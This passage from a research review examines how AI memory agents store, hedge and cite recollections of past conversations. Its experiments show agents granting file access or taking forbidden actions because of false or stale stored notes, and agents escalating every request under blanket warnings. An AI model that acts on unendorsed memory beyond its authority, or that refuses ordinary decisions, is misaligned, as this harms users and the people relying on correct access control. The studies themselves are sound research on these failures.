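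5. Invite a correction where a mistake would matter. An agent about to plan a dinner around an allergy should ask whether it has the allergy right. It needn't ask whether the user still likes crime novels.

The third step is easy to get wrong because a claim about a past conversation can express two kinds of doubt. The user was unsure whether the sister would move, and the agent may be unsure what the user said. "You said she might move" expresses the user's doubt, and "I think you said she was moving" expresses the agent's. If the agent has the March message, the second reply adds a doubt about the record that the agent has no reason to have and leaves out the doubt the user expressed.

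Here are replies for four strengths of evidence, from strongest to weakest.

| What the system finds | What it supports | A matching reply |
|---|---|---|
| The March message, with its speaker and date | The user thought a move was possible. | "In March you said you thought your sister might move to Lisbon in June. Did she go?" |
| Only the note "User's sister is moving to Lisbon", saved in March | The subject came up. How definite the plan was is unclear. | "I have a note from March about your sister moving to Lisbon, but not your exact words, so I can't tell how definite it was." |
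| No mention of a move, but a question from April about rents in Lisbon "for my sister" | The sister may have been interested in living there. | "I gathered your sister might be thinking about Lisbon, because you asked me about rents there for her." |
| An undated note, "family, Portugal?", with no speaker | Almost nothing | "I may be mixing this up, but did someone in your family have plans to do with Portugal?" |

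The second reply is the clumsiest, and an agent whose system keeps only notes will probably need it most often. The fourth is close to the point where it might be better to say nothing. To sort its evidence into these rows, the agent needs the speaker, the date and preferably the original words. Retrieval scores are a doubtful substitute for these.

### Saying less when less is certain

Besides adding "I think", an agent can weaken a claim by making it less precise, as people often do. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) studied this in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*. They asked people questions with numerical answers, had them answer at both a precise and a coarse level, and let them choose which answer to give. People tended to give the precise answer if they were confident enough in it and otherwise gave the coarse one. They were trying to be informative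 as well as right, since the coarse answer would always have been safer.

If $g$ stands for a level of detail and $p(g)$ for the probability that the claim is right at that level, the rule is to choose the finest $g$ for which

$$p(g)\ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the standard. The rule works because removing a detail can never make a claim less likely to be true. Suppose an agent puts the probability that the user mentioned a possible move to Lisbon in June at 0.6, a possible move to Lisbon at 0.85, and a possible move abroad at 0.95. With a standard of 0.8, it should mention Lisbon and leave out June. With a standard of 0.9, it should mention only a move abroad.

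The people in these experiments were answering general-knowledge questions, which is a different task from remembering what a friend said in March. They also had a feeling of confidence that was accurate enough to be useful. A language model needs something similar, or it will leave out the wrong details.

By default, models seem to give too much detail. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva graded answers at several levels of detail, so that a correct year could earn credit where the exact date was wrong. Models using standard methods of generation tended to give specific answers that were often incorrect. The researchers then had a model answer a question several times and state only what the answers had in common. If one answer gives 3 June and another gives 12 June, the combined answer is "June". This method raised accuracy by almost 20 percentage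 points on average, when answers counted as accurate if they were correct at any level of detail.

This method could suit claims about past conversations, but it only detects details that vary from one attempt to the next. If a note in memory is clear but wrong, every attempt will repeat the error.

### An agent with three levels of confidence

Stern and Nadel (2026), in *Drawing on Memory*, built graded confidence into a working memory system. Their agent writes two entries for anything it judges worth keeping. The fact trace is a structured record with a timestamp and a confidence level. The scene trace is a short made-up picture that contains the same details. For a user who raised $200 at a church bake sale and ran five kilometres in 35 minutes, the scene is a corkboard with a race bib pinned beside a church bulletin. The scene trace is based on experiments in which people remembered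 words better after drawing them than after writing them down.

The agent follows a three-state protocol to answer questions. If it finds both the fact and the scene, it reconstructs the scene internally and answers with high confidence. If it finds only the fact, it answers with medium confidence and must not make up a scene. If it finds neither, it replies that it doesn't have that information stored.

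Stern and Nadel compared this agent with one that stored facts in the same format but never wrote scenes. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and processed a version of LongMemEval with 4,575 sessions and 100 questions. GPT-4o graded the answers. The overall figures cover the 99 questions that could be graded for both agents.

| Type of question | Facts and scenes | Facts only |
|---|---|---|
| One session holds the answer | 75% | 75% |
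| Several sessions combined | 50% | 20% |
| Facts that changed | 80% | 55% |
| Order and timing of events | 65% | 25% |
| Unanswerable | 100% | 95% |
| Overall | 73.7% | 53.5% |

The overall gain is 20.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1 to 29.3. The agent with scenes got 22 questions right that the other missed, and the reverse happened twice. Each type has only about 20 questions, so the results for individual types are much less certain.

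These results don't isolate the effect of the wording rule. The agent with scenes had written a scene for 92% of the sessions it stored anything from, so the protocol called for high confidence almost whenever it found something. The agent without scenes never had a reason to express more than medium confidence. The two agents therefore differed in both storage and permitted confidence, and the grader checked only whether the answers were correct. The storage probably accounts for the gains, because they were on questions about change, timing and combinations of events, where richer records should help most.

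The results also don't show whether the three states are meaningful levels of confidence. The agent with scenes missed 26 of the 80 answerable questions. Stern and Nadel don't break the results down by state, so readers can't tell how many of those misses came with high confidence, or whether high-confidence answers were right more often than medium ones.

The rule itself also has a problem, because finding a scene raises the agent's confidence even though each scene ends with a disclaimer that it is "Not evidence". A scene for the Lisbon remark might show a suitcase by the door and a calendar open at June, and it would look much the same whether the user had said "is moving" or "might move".

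Before the system stores anything, it rates each session from 0 to 2 on relevance, specificity and explicitness, and it keeps sessions that total 3 or more. A session that scores 1 for relevance, 2 for specificity and 0 for explicitness passes, although the user only implied the fact. Under the protocol, the agent could then write a scene and later repeat the implied fact with high confidence. Tying the wording to the explicitness score, which the system already computes, would match it more closely to the strength of the evidence.

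There is thus almost no direct evidence that confidence-aware phrasing reduces fabricated recollections. This experiment comes closest, but it measures fabrication only with unanswerable questions, and the two agents differed on just one of them. An agent with no memory instructions got all of these questions right by declining every time, because it had saved nothing it could use.

A proper test would give the same model the same retrieved text and change only the instructions on wording. Someone would then check each recollection claim against the log and count the unsupported ones, including those that are hedged. "I may be mixing this up, but I think your sister found a flat near the river" is still a fabricated recollection if nobody mentioned a flat. If the method reduces the number of unsupported claims, it will most likely do so through its first two steps, in which the agent looks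 for support. The choice of verb will mainly affect how much harm the remaining unsupported claims do.

### Making hedges mean something

The third step also assumes that a model's words can follow its confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). They estimated a model's own confidence in an answer by asking the question again several times and checking how often the new answers contradicted it. A language model then rated how decisive the original wording was. For a reply $R$ containing a set of claims $A(R)$, they defined faithfulness as

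$$F(R)=1-\frac{1}{|A(R)|}\sum_{a\in A(R)}\bigl|\operatorname{dec}(a)-\operatorname{conf}(a)\bigr|$$

Here $\operatorname{dec}(a)$ is the decisiveness of a claim $a$ and $\operatorname{conf}(a)$ is the model's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. If the model states a claim without any hedging but has a confidence of 0.4 in it, the claim gets a score of 0.4.

The models, from the Gemini and GPT families, answered decisively almost all the time, even when repeated attempts gave different answers. Prompts that asked them to express uncertainty produced hedges, but the hedges didn't match the models' confidence well, so readers would have learned little from them.

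In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, to write paragraphs containing phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". The training rewarded a paragraph when a simulated reader could use it to make well-calibrated predictions about related questions. The model was better calibrated than models trained only to be factual, with similar accuracy, and much of the benefit carried over to scientific and biomedical questions. Both this reward and the argument about "you told me" are based on what a reader can conclude from the text.

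Work from 2025 made the training signal simpler. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and rewarded it with

$$r = c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for poor forecasts. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

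$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when $q=p$, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Ordinary training that rewards only correct answers made calibration worse in their experiments, while this reward improved it at no cost in accuracy.

Accurate confidence scores don't guarantee accurate wording. *MetaFaith* (2025), by Liu, Yona and colleagues, tested many models and found that most failed to match their language to their confidence. Standard prompts helped only a little, and some methods for making confidence track the facts made the wording less faithful to the model's confidence. Instructions modelled on how people reflect on their own thinking improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Wording can therefore be improved without retraining, at least on questions of fact.

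Recollection claims may be a harder case. In the delayed test of the 2026 experiment by Ranjan and colleagues described earlier, the models' confidence about where a word came from was unrelated to whether they were right. Even if a model reported such confidence faithfully, the user would learn nothing about whether the claim was right. A memory agent may do better to base its wording on something outside the model, such as whether the system found the original message, and to use the model's own confidence as a secondary signal. Training on the Brier score could also work, but the trainers would need reliable conversation logs to mark each claim right or wrong. The obvious source is invented users with scripted lives, like those in HaluMem.

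### The agent that hedges everything

A common objection is that a model under pressure to express doubt will learn to attach "I may be wrong" to everything. It would then never be caught in a confident error, and its users would soon stop noticing the phrase. Askell and Carlsmith don't want "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. They consider deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people a breach of honesty, which they call epistemic cowardice. They also want an agent to neither overstate nor understate its confidence, so an agent that has the March message and replies "I think you may have mentioned a sister" fails to meet their standard.

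OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, put a price on needless hedging. It ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Suppose that hedging a right claim loses a value $c$ and hedging a wrong claim saves a value $b$. If the claim has a probability $p$ of being right, hedging pays when

$$(1-p)\,b>p\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\frac{b}{b+c}$$

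For small talk about a sister, $b$ and $c$ may be about equal, so the agent should hedge when its confidence is below 0.5. For an allergy, $b$ might be nine times as large as $c$, so the agent should hedge when its confidence is below 0.9. An agent that hedges everything behaves as if $c$ were zero.

This calculation creates a problem for the view, though, because if the agent hedges more when the stakes are high, the user can't tell whether "I think you said" reflects weak evidence or an important subject. It would be better to let the verb depend only on the evidence and handle the stakes in the fifth step, by asking for confirmation. An agent with a clear record could then say "You told me in March that you're allergic to shellfish. Is that still right?" without pretending to doubt it.

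In training, the Brier score gives some protection against uniform hedging. Suppose half of an agent's claims have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 50% chance. If it states a confidence of 0.7 for all of them, its calibration error is zero, but its average penalty is 0.21. If it states 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, the penalty falls to 0.17.

An agent that can choose what to claim can get an almost perfect score by making vague claims with complete confidence. For example, "You once told me something about your family" is nearly always right. Goldsmith and colleagues' subjects avoided answers like that because they wanted to be informative as well as correct. A reward for recollection claims would also have to give credit for useful detail, but too much credit would again encourage unsupported details like the flat near the river.

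## The view that the stored record must keep its source and its doubts

Rules about wording can help an agent express only the doubts that its memory has kept. If the system dropped "I think" and "might" when it wrote a note in March, the agent that reads the note in September can't tell that the speaker was unsure. People who hold this view therefore want to fix the record before setting rules about wording, so that every stored item includes who said it, when, and how firmly.

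Here is one way the Lisbon remark could lose all three. Memory systems already do things like this, and no single step looks reckless.

| Step | What the system holds afterwards | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| The user speaks | User, 12 March: "I think my sister might move to Lisbon in June." | Nothing |
| A model extracts a fact | "User's sister is moving to Lisbon." | Both hedges and the month of the move |
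| The system saves the bare sentence | The same sentence, with no label | The speaker and the date |
| A model merges it with an April question about rents | "User's sister is moving to Lisbon and needs a flat." | The line between what the user said and what the system inferred |
| A model updates it after June | "User's sister lives in Lisbon." | Any sign that the move was only a possibility |

Better instructions on wording would come too late to help here. Let $C$ be the consolidation step and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be two possible conversations. In $h_1$ the user thinks the sister might move, and in $h_2$ the user says she has signed a lease. If both produce the same note,

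$$C(h_1)=C(h_2)=m$$

then an agent that sees only the question and $m$ has to treat the two users alike. It could still be calibrated on average, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone pick out the firm plans. A stronger model would do no better, because the difference between the two conversations isn't in its prompt.

### A promotion that didn't last

Kwon tested what agents do with notes of this kind. The tests concern access to files, where wrong decisions are easy to count. An agent decides whether Alice, an invented employee, may open a file. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. The agent can grant the request, deny it or escalate it to a person.

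The case closest to ordinary use involves no lying. Early in a long session, a user mentions that Alice has become an admin, and later she goes back to being a viewer. Kwon gave whole sessions like this to Mem0 and to LangMem, another product that consolidates memories, and then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide on requests using the stored notes.

When the session mentioned the reversal, both products corrected the note, and the agent made no wrong grants in 16 requests. When the reversal happened somewhere the memory system had no access to, both products kept the promotion as an unqualified fact in all four sessions. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with Mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem. The result shows that an honest remark can go stale and mislead an agent. It can't show how often this happens in real products, because Kwon wrote the sessions for the test.

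A verbatim log would not have contained the reversal either. It would only have shown the agent that someone made a remark on a certain day. Even that might not have been enough, because one of Mem0's notes also kept a date. It placed the promotion "around June 19, 2026" and recorded that Alice "is now handling deploys for the team". A date helps only if the agent uses it to question whether the fact still holds.

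Kwon also compared the two products with a store that kept each turn word for word. Given five differently worded remarks about the promotion, both products produced a plain statement of fact every time, while the verbatim store never did. One of the remarks was made in passing, between a comment about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye, and Mem0 turned it into a dated sentence that reads like a staff record.

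These remarks were more casual than doubtful, though Kwon describes them as hedged. None contained "probably" or "might", and the count measures whether the stored sentence still shows that someone said it. The verbatim store was almost certain to pass this test, since it puts "user:" in front of every turn. So the 100% and 0% are good evidence that these products leave out the speaker, but weaker evidence about how they treat hedges.

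In a smaller test that looked directly at hedges, Kwon gave remarks about twelve invented people to Zep, which stores facts as a graph with dates. Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as a flat fact, but it recorded a rumour of a promotion as one in 11 of 12 cases. It also dropped the named source of a claim in all 12, although it kept the original turns alongside. This suggests that Zep could preserve the doubt in "my sister might move to Lisbon", but would probably drop the mother as the source of "my mother says my sister is moving to Lisbon".

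### How agents respond to the wording of their own notes

To find out which losses matter, Kwon put one false claim, that Alice is an admin, into the prompts of five models in different wordings. The table gives the percentage of the 72 requests per wording that each model wrongly granted. A rate of 81% means the model granted every request the false clearance would cover.

| Wording of the note | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
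|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| With "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| With "reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| With "probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the source made almost no difference, except with Haiku. This doesn't settle whether records should keep their sources, because the agents were deciding what to do, not what to say about the past. The record "A user states that Alice is an admin" fully supports the reply "you told me Alice is an admin". It leads to an error only when the agent treats the statement as established fact, and Kwon acknowledges that calling such a grant unauthorised was a choice made for the experiment. Keeping the speaker in the record lets the agent attribute the claim to the user, and keeping the hedge lets it add that the user was unsure.

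The word "reportedly" had almost no effect. Sonnet granted 19 requests even though its explanations mentioned the weak basis in 18 of them. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned it in their 19 grants. Newer models seem to do better. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tried, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings.

"Probably" also worked less well in a second task, where the agent approved expenses against a budget figure that was too high. When the figure was stated without a hedge, each model wrongly approved 38% of the requests. Adding "probably around" before the figure cut Haiku's rate to 5% but Sonnet's only to 33%, perhaps because a model can do arithmetic with a hedged number as easily as with a firm one.

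Rather than rewrite the notes, a designer might leave them flat and attach a warning. Kwon tried a mild one and a strong one.

The mild warning was a tag that marked the note as unverified. It cut wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. It also made some agents reluctant to use correct notes. Given a correct note, Haiku escalated 74% of the requests it should have decided, and Qwen escalated none. Kwon argues that a model can easily ignore a tag because the sentence beside it is still as confident as before. Writing the doubt into the claim itself worked better.

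The strong warning told the agent that the note was unreliable and that it should escalate any decision that depended on it. This prevented nearly all wrong grants, but only because the agents stopped deciding. Even when the note was correct, all five models escalated every request. An agent that treated its memory of conversations this way would answer every question about the user's sister with "I can't be sure", whether it had the March message or no record.

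*When Memory Becomes Authority* found much the same with later models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its customer-service tasks, some notes permitted an action and others did not. A general warning that memory may be distorted cut forbidden actions from 50.3% to 26.2%, and permitted ones from 49.4% to 26.1%. The warning made the agents act less often but did not make them better at telling the two kinds of notes apart.

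Models in Kwon's tests made good decisions again when they could check the note against another source. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that listed Alice's real clearance, and each then decided all 30 requests correctly without escalating. Kwon reports that the models followed the directory even when nothing told them to distrust the note. Kwon designed the directory to always be correct.

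An agent can check a claim about what a user said against the original message. To find out whether the user's sister moved in the end, it needs a newer source, most obviously the user.

### Telling the writer to keep the doubt

Consolidation can keep hedges. Kwon changed the instructions for the model that extracts facts, telling it to keep any hedge or attribution and "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the store still captured the claim in all five cases. Firm statements stayed firm and agents still acted on them, so the instruction hadn't made every note vague. The model still dropped some hedges.

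*When Memory Becomes Authority* tests the same idea on a larger scale, with 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it in only one of them. In the other, it comes from another source, such as an assistant's suggestion or an outside report, and the user never adopts it. Seven models wrote notes under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing products.

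In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models stored some claims from elsewhere with more standing than their source allowed, for instance as a fact or decision of the user's own. On average, this happened to 17.8% of such claims. The models left out another 74.0%, which kept that figure down, and stored only 8.2% with their standing intact. Leaving a claim out prevents a false "you told me", but it can lead to a false denial later.

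When the researchers marked the claim so that the models had to keep it, the share that gained standing rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim cut that share to 9.9%. The models still kept 82.5% of the claims, compared with 83.5% without the instruction. This short instruction therefore removed most of the problem, at least for claims the models had to record.

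How the record stores the source also matters. Agents took the forbidden action in 40.5% of cases when the text of the note named the source, compared with 50.3% when it didn't. A separate label for the claim's standing, such as "authorized" or "unendorsed", reduced the rate to 5.8%, and using the label while also naming the source in the text reduced it to 2.7%. Agents took permitted actions slightly more often.

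A model can assign the labels instead of people. In a test of the whole process, a model did this by finding the message behind each note. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and permitted actions went from 139 to 140.

Neither Kwon nor *When Memory Becomes Authority* measured how agents word claims about the past. An agent that heeds a label when changing a booking will probably also heed it when choosing between "you said" and "I gathered", but this would need to be tested.

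### Notes that lead back to the original words

Even when a model is told to keep hedges, the only record of a remark is still the model's wording of it. Several designs also keep the original and link the note to it, so a system can search the notes and read the originals. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) finds that extracted facts are easier to search, but that they cover 14.5% less of the wording of the right answers than the original dialogue does. In a review of earlier comparisons, *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) reports that the design study for LongMemEval got its best results by storing each exchange separately, and that extracted facts helped as extra search keys.

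Search alone won't single out the hedged version. Kwon compared embeddings of the sentences about Alice and found a cosine similarity of 0.91 between the flat claim and the one with "probably", about the same as between two flat versions (0.90). The system therefore has to be designed to show the agent the original.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe a system called MEMIR that separates three kinds of material. Spans are the exact words of the conversation. Cues, such as names and dates, help with searching. Claims are sentences that a model has written, and only claims count as facts. The idea comes from research on how people tell the origins of their memories apart. Every claim or cue $x$ must satisfy

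$$\varnothing\neq\operatorname{sup}(x)\subseteq\mathcal{S}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of spans and $\operatorname{sup}(x)$ the ones that support $x$. In words, a claim without at least one piece of original text behind it can't enter the store. A search may hit a span or a cue, but the system then follows the links to a claim and passes on the claim with its evidence and dates. The answering model also has instructions to reply that the evidence is insufficient when it is.

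On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 points, and the best of five other systems averaged 40.7. On questions that a system should decline to answer, MEMIR scored 37.5, and the next best system scored 25.0. If the ten types of question are equally common, that is about 15 of 40 questions against 10, so the lead is small, and MEMIR still failed most of these questions. On LoCoMo, MEMIR scored highest on questions about single facts and dates, but some other systems scored higher on questions that combine several facts.

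The constraint could also accept the Lisbon note, "User's sister is moving to Lisbon", because the note can point to the March sentence and the rule checks only that support exists, not that it's enough. *Eywa* (2026) describes a system that solves part of this problem by comparing each extracted fact with its source before accepting it. A good comparison would reject "is moving", but it couldn't show whether the user was wrong or joking. *Eywa* states that a link to a source doesn't establish truth.

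A check like that can also be too strict. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that the citations a model attaches to its notes may cover only part of the evidence. Suppose the user wrote in May, "She's signed the lease, so that's settled." The note "is moving" would then be right, but a checker that read only the March sentence would reject it. The paper therefore judges each note twice, once against its citations and once against the wider history up to when the note was written.

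*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce how much original text must be read. It keeps the full log in unalterable pages of about 1,000 tokens, along with an index of summaries that link to those pages. For each question, a small model called a router checks whether the matching summaries are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages and, if necessary, searches further, for at most three rounds. On LoCoMo the three ways of answering compare as follows.

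| What the system reads | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 s |
| Summaries, then the log if needed | 85.1% | 3,396 | 6.8 s |
| The log every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 s |

Zhu and colleagues report that routing used 54.1% fewer input tokens than reading the log every time. That figure excludes the 584 tokens that the router itself reads. Including them reduces the saving to about 46%. Routing lost more accuracy on LongMemEval, where it scored 75.2%, compared with 80.8% for reading the log.

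The links themselves added 1.5 percentage points to accuracy on LoCoMo. All of that gain came from questions where the system went back to the log. It answered 81.7% of those correctly with links and 77.5% without them. Most of the wrong answers from summaries alone occurred because the summaries lacked a detail or had blurred it, as when "Sweden" became "her home country".

The router saves the system from opening the log for every question, but a lost hedge could do the most damage there. It opened the log for only 71.7% of the questions that needed it, leaving more than a quarter to be answered from inadequate summaries. "Her home country" is visibly incomplete when the question is which country, but "User's sister is moving to Lisbon", with its hedge dropped, looks like a full answer to a question about the sister. A router would probably not open the log to check it. A two-level store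 therefore still needs summaries that keep their hedges.

The third design, *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), separates what people wrote from what the system inferred. One part of the store holds lasting facts about the user, which the software copies by fixed rules from the user's own notes. Another holds inferences, which later experience can revise. Every item records its origin (such as dialogue, document or inference), its creation time and a pointer to the evidence. The agent may cite only items it has opened, and it must abstain if it can't support an answer with them.

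With its best model, this system answered 95.6% of the LongMemEval questions correctly, just ahead of the 94.9% that Zhu and Wu list for the best earlier system. It scored at least 92.2% with each of seven other models. But it also searches three kinds of memory at once, and Zhu and Wu haven't yet tested what each contributes, so it's unclear how much of the score comes from separating facts from inferences. Their claim that the citation rule makes fabrication structurally impossible seems too strong. The rule stops an agent from citing a page it never opened, but an agent could open the March message, cite it and still write that the sister has found a flat. The system also attaches a confidence to each answer, and Zhu and Wu list calibrating it as future work.

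### A record of the Lisbon remark

The designs store much of the same information. Wang and colleagues recommend that every write to memory include the type of source, the time, who or what wrote it, the evidence, how the text was changed, a confidence level and a history of updates. In *REMORA*, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) built a voice assistant for people with memory loss whose records hold the time, the speaker, the exact words, a summary, search data and a pointer to the transcript. A record of the March remark could combine the two lists.

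| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "I think my sister might move to Lisbon in June." |
| Speaker | The user |
| Date of the remark | 12 March 2026 |
| Link | That message in that conversation |
| Note for searching | The user thinks their sister might move to Lisbon in June. |
| Kind | Stated by the user |
| The user's doubt | "I think" and "might" |
| The system's doubt | None, since it copied the words |
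| Time of the event | June 2026 |
| History | A model wrote the note on 12 March. No later changes. |
| Later evidence | None as of September |

The two fields for doubt are an addition. They need to be separate because a single confidence score couldn't show whether the user or the system was unsure. The date of the remark and the time of the event also need separate fields. Without both, an agent can't work out in September that the time of the possible move has passed.

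If a background process concludes after June that the sister may have moved, it should write a second record and leave the first unchanged. The second record would have "inference" as its kind and a link to the first as its evidence. It would have no speaker and no exact words, so it could not support "you told me she lives in Lisbon". If the user later says that she stayed at home, a third record can replace the second without erasing what the user said in March. Spencer released a memory library with a related safeguard, which never lets an agent assert a fact supported only by third parties.

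Keeping all this is of little use unless the answering model reads it. In REMORA, that model reads the summary, and the exact words are there for users who ask what a memory is based on. If the summary drops "might", the answer will too, even though users can still look up the exact words. A remark is usually about as short as the note, so for a claim about what someone said, a system can send the model both without adding much text.

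### What fuller records cost

Storage is the smallest expense, and most of the money goes to reading. In *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), the histories averaged 101,601 tokens, which is roughly 400 kilobytes of text, less than a typical phone photo. A system that extracted facts needed to pass only 2,909 tokens to the model for each user, about one thirty-fifth as much. Models that read the whole history recalled more on most tests, but the cost rose with every conversation. This is a reason not to read everything every time, but a much weaker reason not to store everything and read only the relevant part when a question calls for it.

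Even then, some of the added time and expense remains. MEMIR needs extra model calls to write its records, which Jin and colleagues list as a limitation. Agent Zero Memory's most accurate version took a median of 16 seconds and cost about 3.5 cents per question. The cheapest version cost less than a fifth of a cent per question, but it was 3.4 percentage points less accurate and slightly slower. A wait that long is acceptable when the question is about a contract but tiresome in small talk about a sister. A first check lets the system skip memory when a message doesn't need it.

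Keeping sources in the record can also take up the user's time. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated 60 sessions of an office assistant with six recent models. The user stated 20 details directly, and 15 more arrived in outside documents such as a supplier's email. The software labelled everything from outside as untrusted and blocked the agent from acting on it until the user confirmed it.

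When everything in the documents was genuine, the labels reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for all six models, from between 89% and 100%. Each outside fact required one question to the user or one confirmation, after which the system kept it as the user's own statement. The burden on the user therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, and an agent that uses the same few facts every week would soon stop asking. The simulated user always knew the answer at once, so the test understates the burden on real people.

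The harm was greater when notes had labels but were consolidated without regard to them. The system merged the user's answers with older notes on the same subject, and the merged note took the untrusted label and later expired, so the model asked the user again. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% to 75% of requests unaided, and between 42% and 52% of their exchanges with the user were about something the user had already told them.

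*When Memory Becomes Authority* reports that agents completed only 5.1% of the tasks they should have when every note was given the lowest standing of any source in the conversation. A system that records sources has to keep them separate when it merges notes, or it will treat even the user's explicit statements as doubtful.

Privacy is the more serious objection. The exact words of a conversation reveal more than a note does, and they often concern someone who never agreed to have them stored, such as the sister in Lisbon whose plans are on file. Jawaid and colleagues conclude from a survey of fifty people and a pilot study that privacy limits the adoption of their assistant more than accuracy does.

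Links help with one part of this, which is deletion. If a user asks the system to forget the sister, it has to find everything that came from the March message, including the summary, the inference about June and the search data. It can't do that reliably without links. Jawaid and colleagues first kept these things in three databases and found that a deletion could succeed in one and fail in another, so a search could still reach supposedly deleted memories. They moved everything into one database so that a deletion removes all of it or nothing. Even with reliable deletion, a full log exposes more to a thief or a court order than a page of notes does.

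A system can keep most of what this view requires without keeping the conversation log. "On 12 March the user said they thought their sister might move to Lisbon in June" preserves the speaker, the date and both hedges. But if the model made a mistake when writing the note, nobody could find out later. Such a note suits users who delete their conversations or turn off the history, and it would let the agent say honestly in September, "I have a note from March that your sister might move to Lisbon, but I no longer have the conversation."

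## The view that an agent should withhold weakly supported recollections

Even a careful record will sometimes hold only a scrap such as "family, Portugal?", with no date or speaker. People who favour withholding think an agent shouldn't base even a heavily hedged claim on it. When support falls below some level, they want the agent to search again, ask the user, or say that it has no record.

The argument is that a false recollection does more harm than a missing one. If an agent fails to remember that a user's sister might move to Lisbon, the user can supply the fact in one sentence. If the agent asks how the sister likes Lisbon when she stayed at home because her relationship ended, an apology doesn't quite make up for the question, and the user will probably wonder what else the agent has wrong. False memories can also do harm that the user doesn't see, when the agent bases advice on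 them.

### People who are free to stay silent

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied what people gain from being allowed to skip questions. They gave 71 students the same general-knowledge test twice. The first time, they had the students answer all 60 questions, guessing if necessary, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, the students could skip questions and earned one shekel for each right answer. Each wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten.

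These are the results for the students who wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

| Condition | Right answers, of those given | Right answers, of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Must answer everything | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| May skip, a wrong answer costs 1 shekel | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| May skip, a wrong answer costs 10 shekels | 88.1% | 38.5% |

The students changed only about 1% of their answers between the two tests, so they became more accurate by leaving answers out, including some right ones. The higher penalty led them to leave out more right answers, but the table doesn't show this because the ten-shekel students happened to know more from the start. After adjusting for that, and including the students who chose from a list, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 44.6% to 39.1% as the penalty rose.

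They explain the results with a model in which a person retrieves the best available answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it if that probability reaches a threshold set by the rewards. With one threshold for each student, the model matched 92% of the decisions to answer or skip.

The model works only if people can judge how likely their answers are to be correct. In another experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith added deceptive questions, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with Sydney. The freedom to skip questions raised accuracy from 27.9% to 75.0% on ordinary questions, but only from 11.8% to 21.0% on deceptive ones. The greater difficulty of the deceptive questions doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy rose from 11.2% to 63.0% on a mix of ordinary and very hard questions with about the same starting score.

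An agent that withholds only doubtful claims would still repeat a note that lost its hedge when it was consolidated, just as a person who is sure that Sydney is Australia's capital would still give that answer.

### When a claim is worth making

The students' problem has an exact solution. Let a right claim be worth 1, silence 0, and let a wrong claim cost $c$. If a claim has a probability $p$ of being right, making it has an expected value of

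$$p-c(1-p)$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong claim does three times as much harm as a right one does good, then $c=3$ and the threshold is 0.75. A claim with a probability of 0.8 has an expected value of $0.8-0.6=0.2$, so the agent should make it. At a probability of 0.7, the expected value is $0.7-0.9=-0.2$, so the agent should withhold it.

For penalties of one and ten shekels, the formula gives thresholds of 0.50 and 0.91. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students who wrote their own answers used thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80, so they were a little too willing to answer when the penalty was ten shekels. *No Special K!* (2007) studied the same kind of decision on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with a penalty of 0.25 in one condition. That gives a threshold of 0.2, which is also the chance of guessing right among five options.

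For an agent, somebody has to choose the costs. The ones below are only illustrations.

| Claim | Cost if wrong ($c$) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
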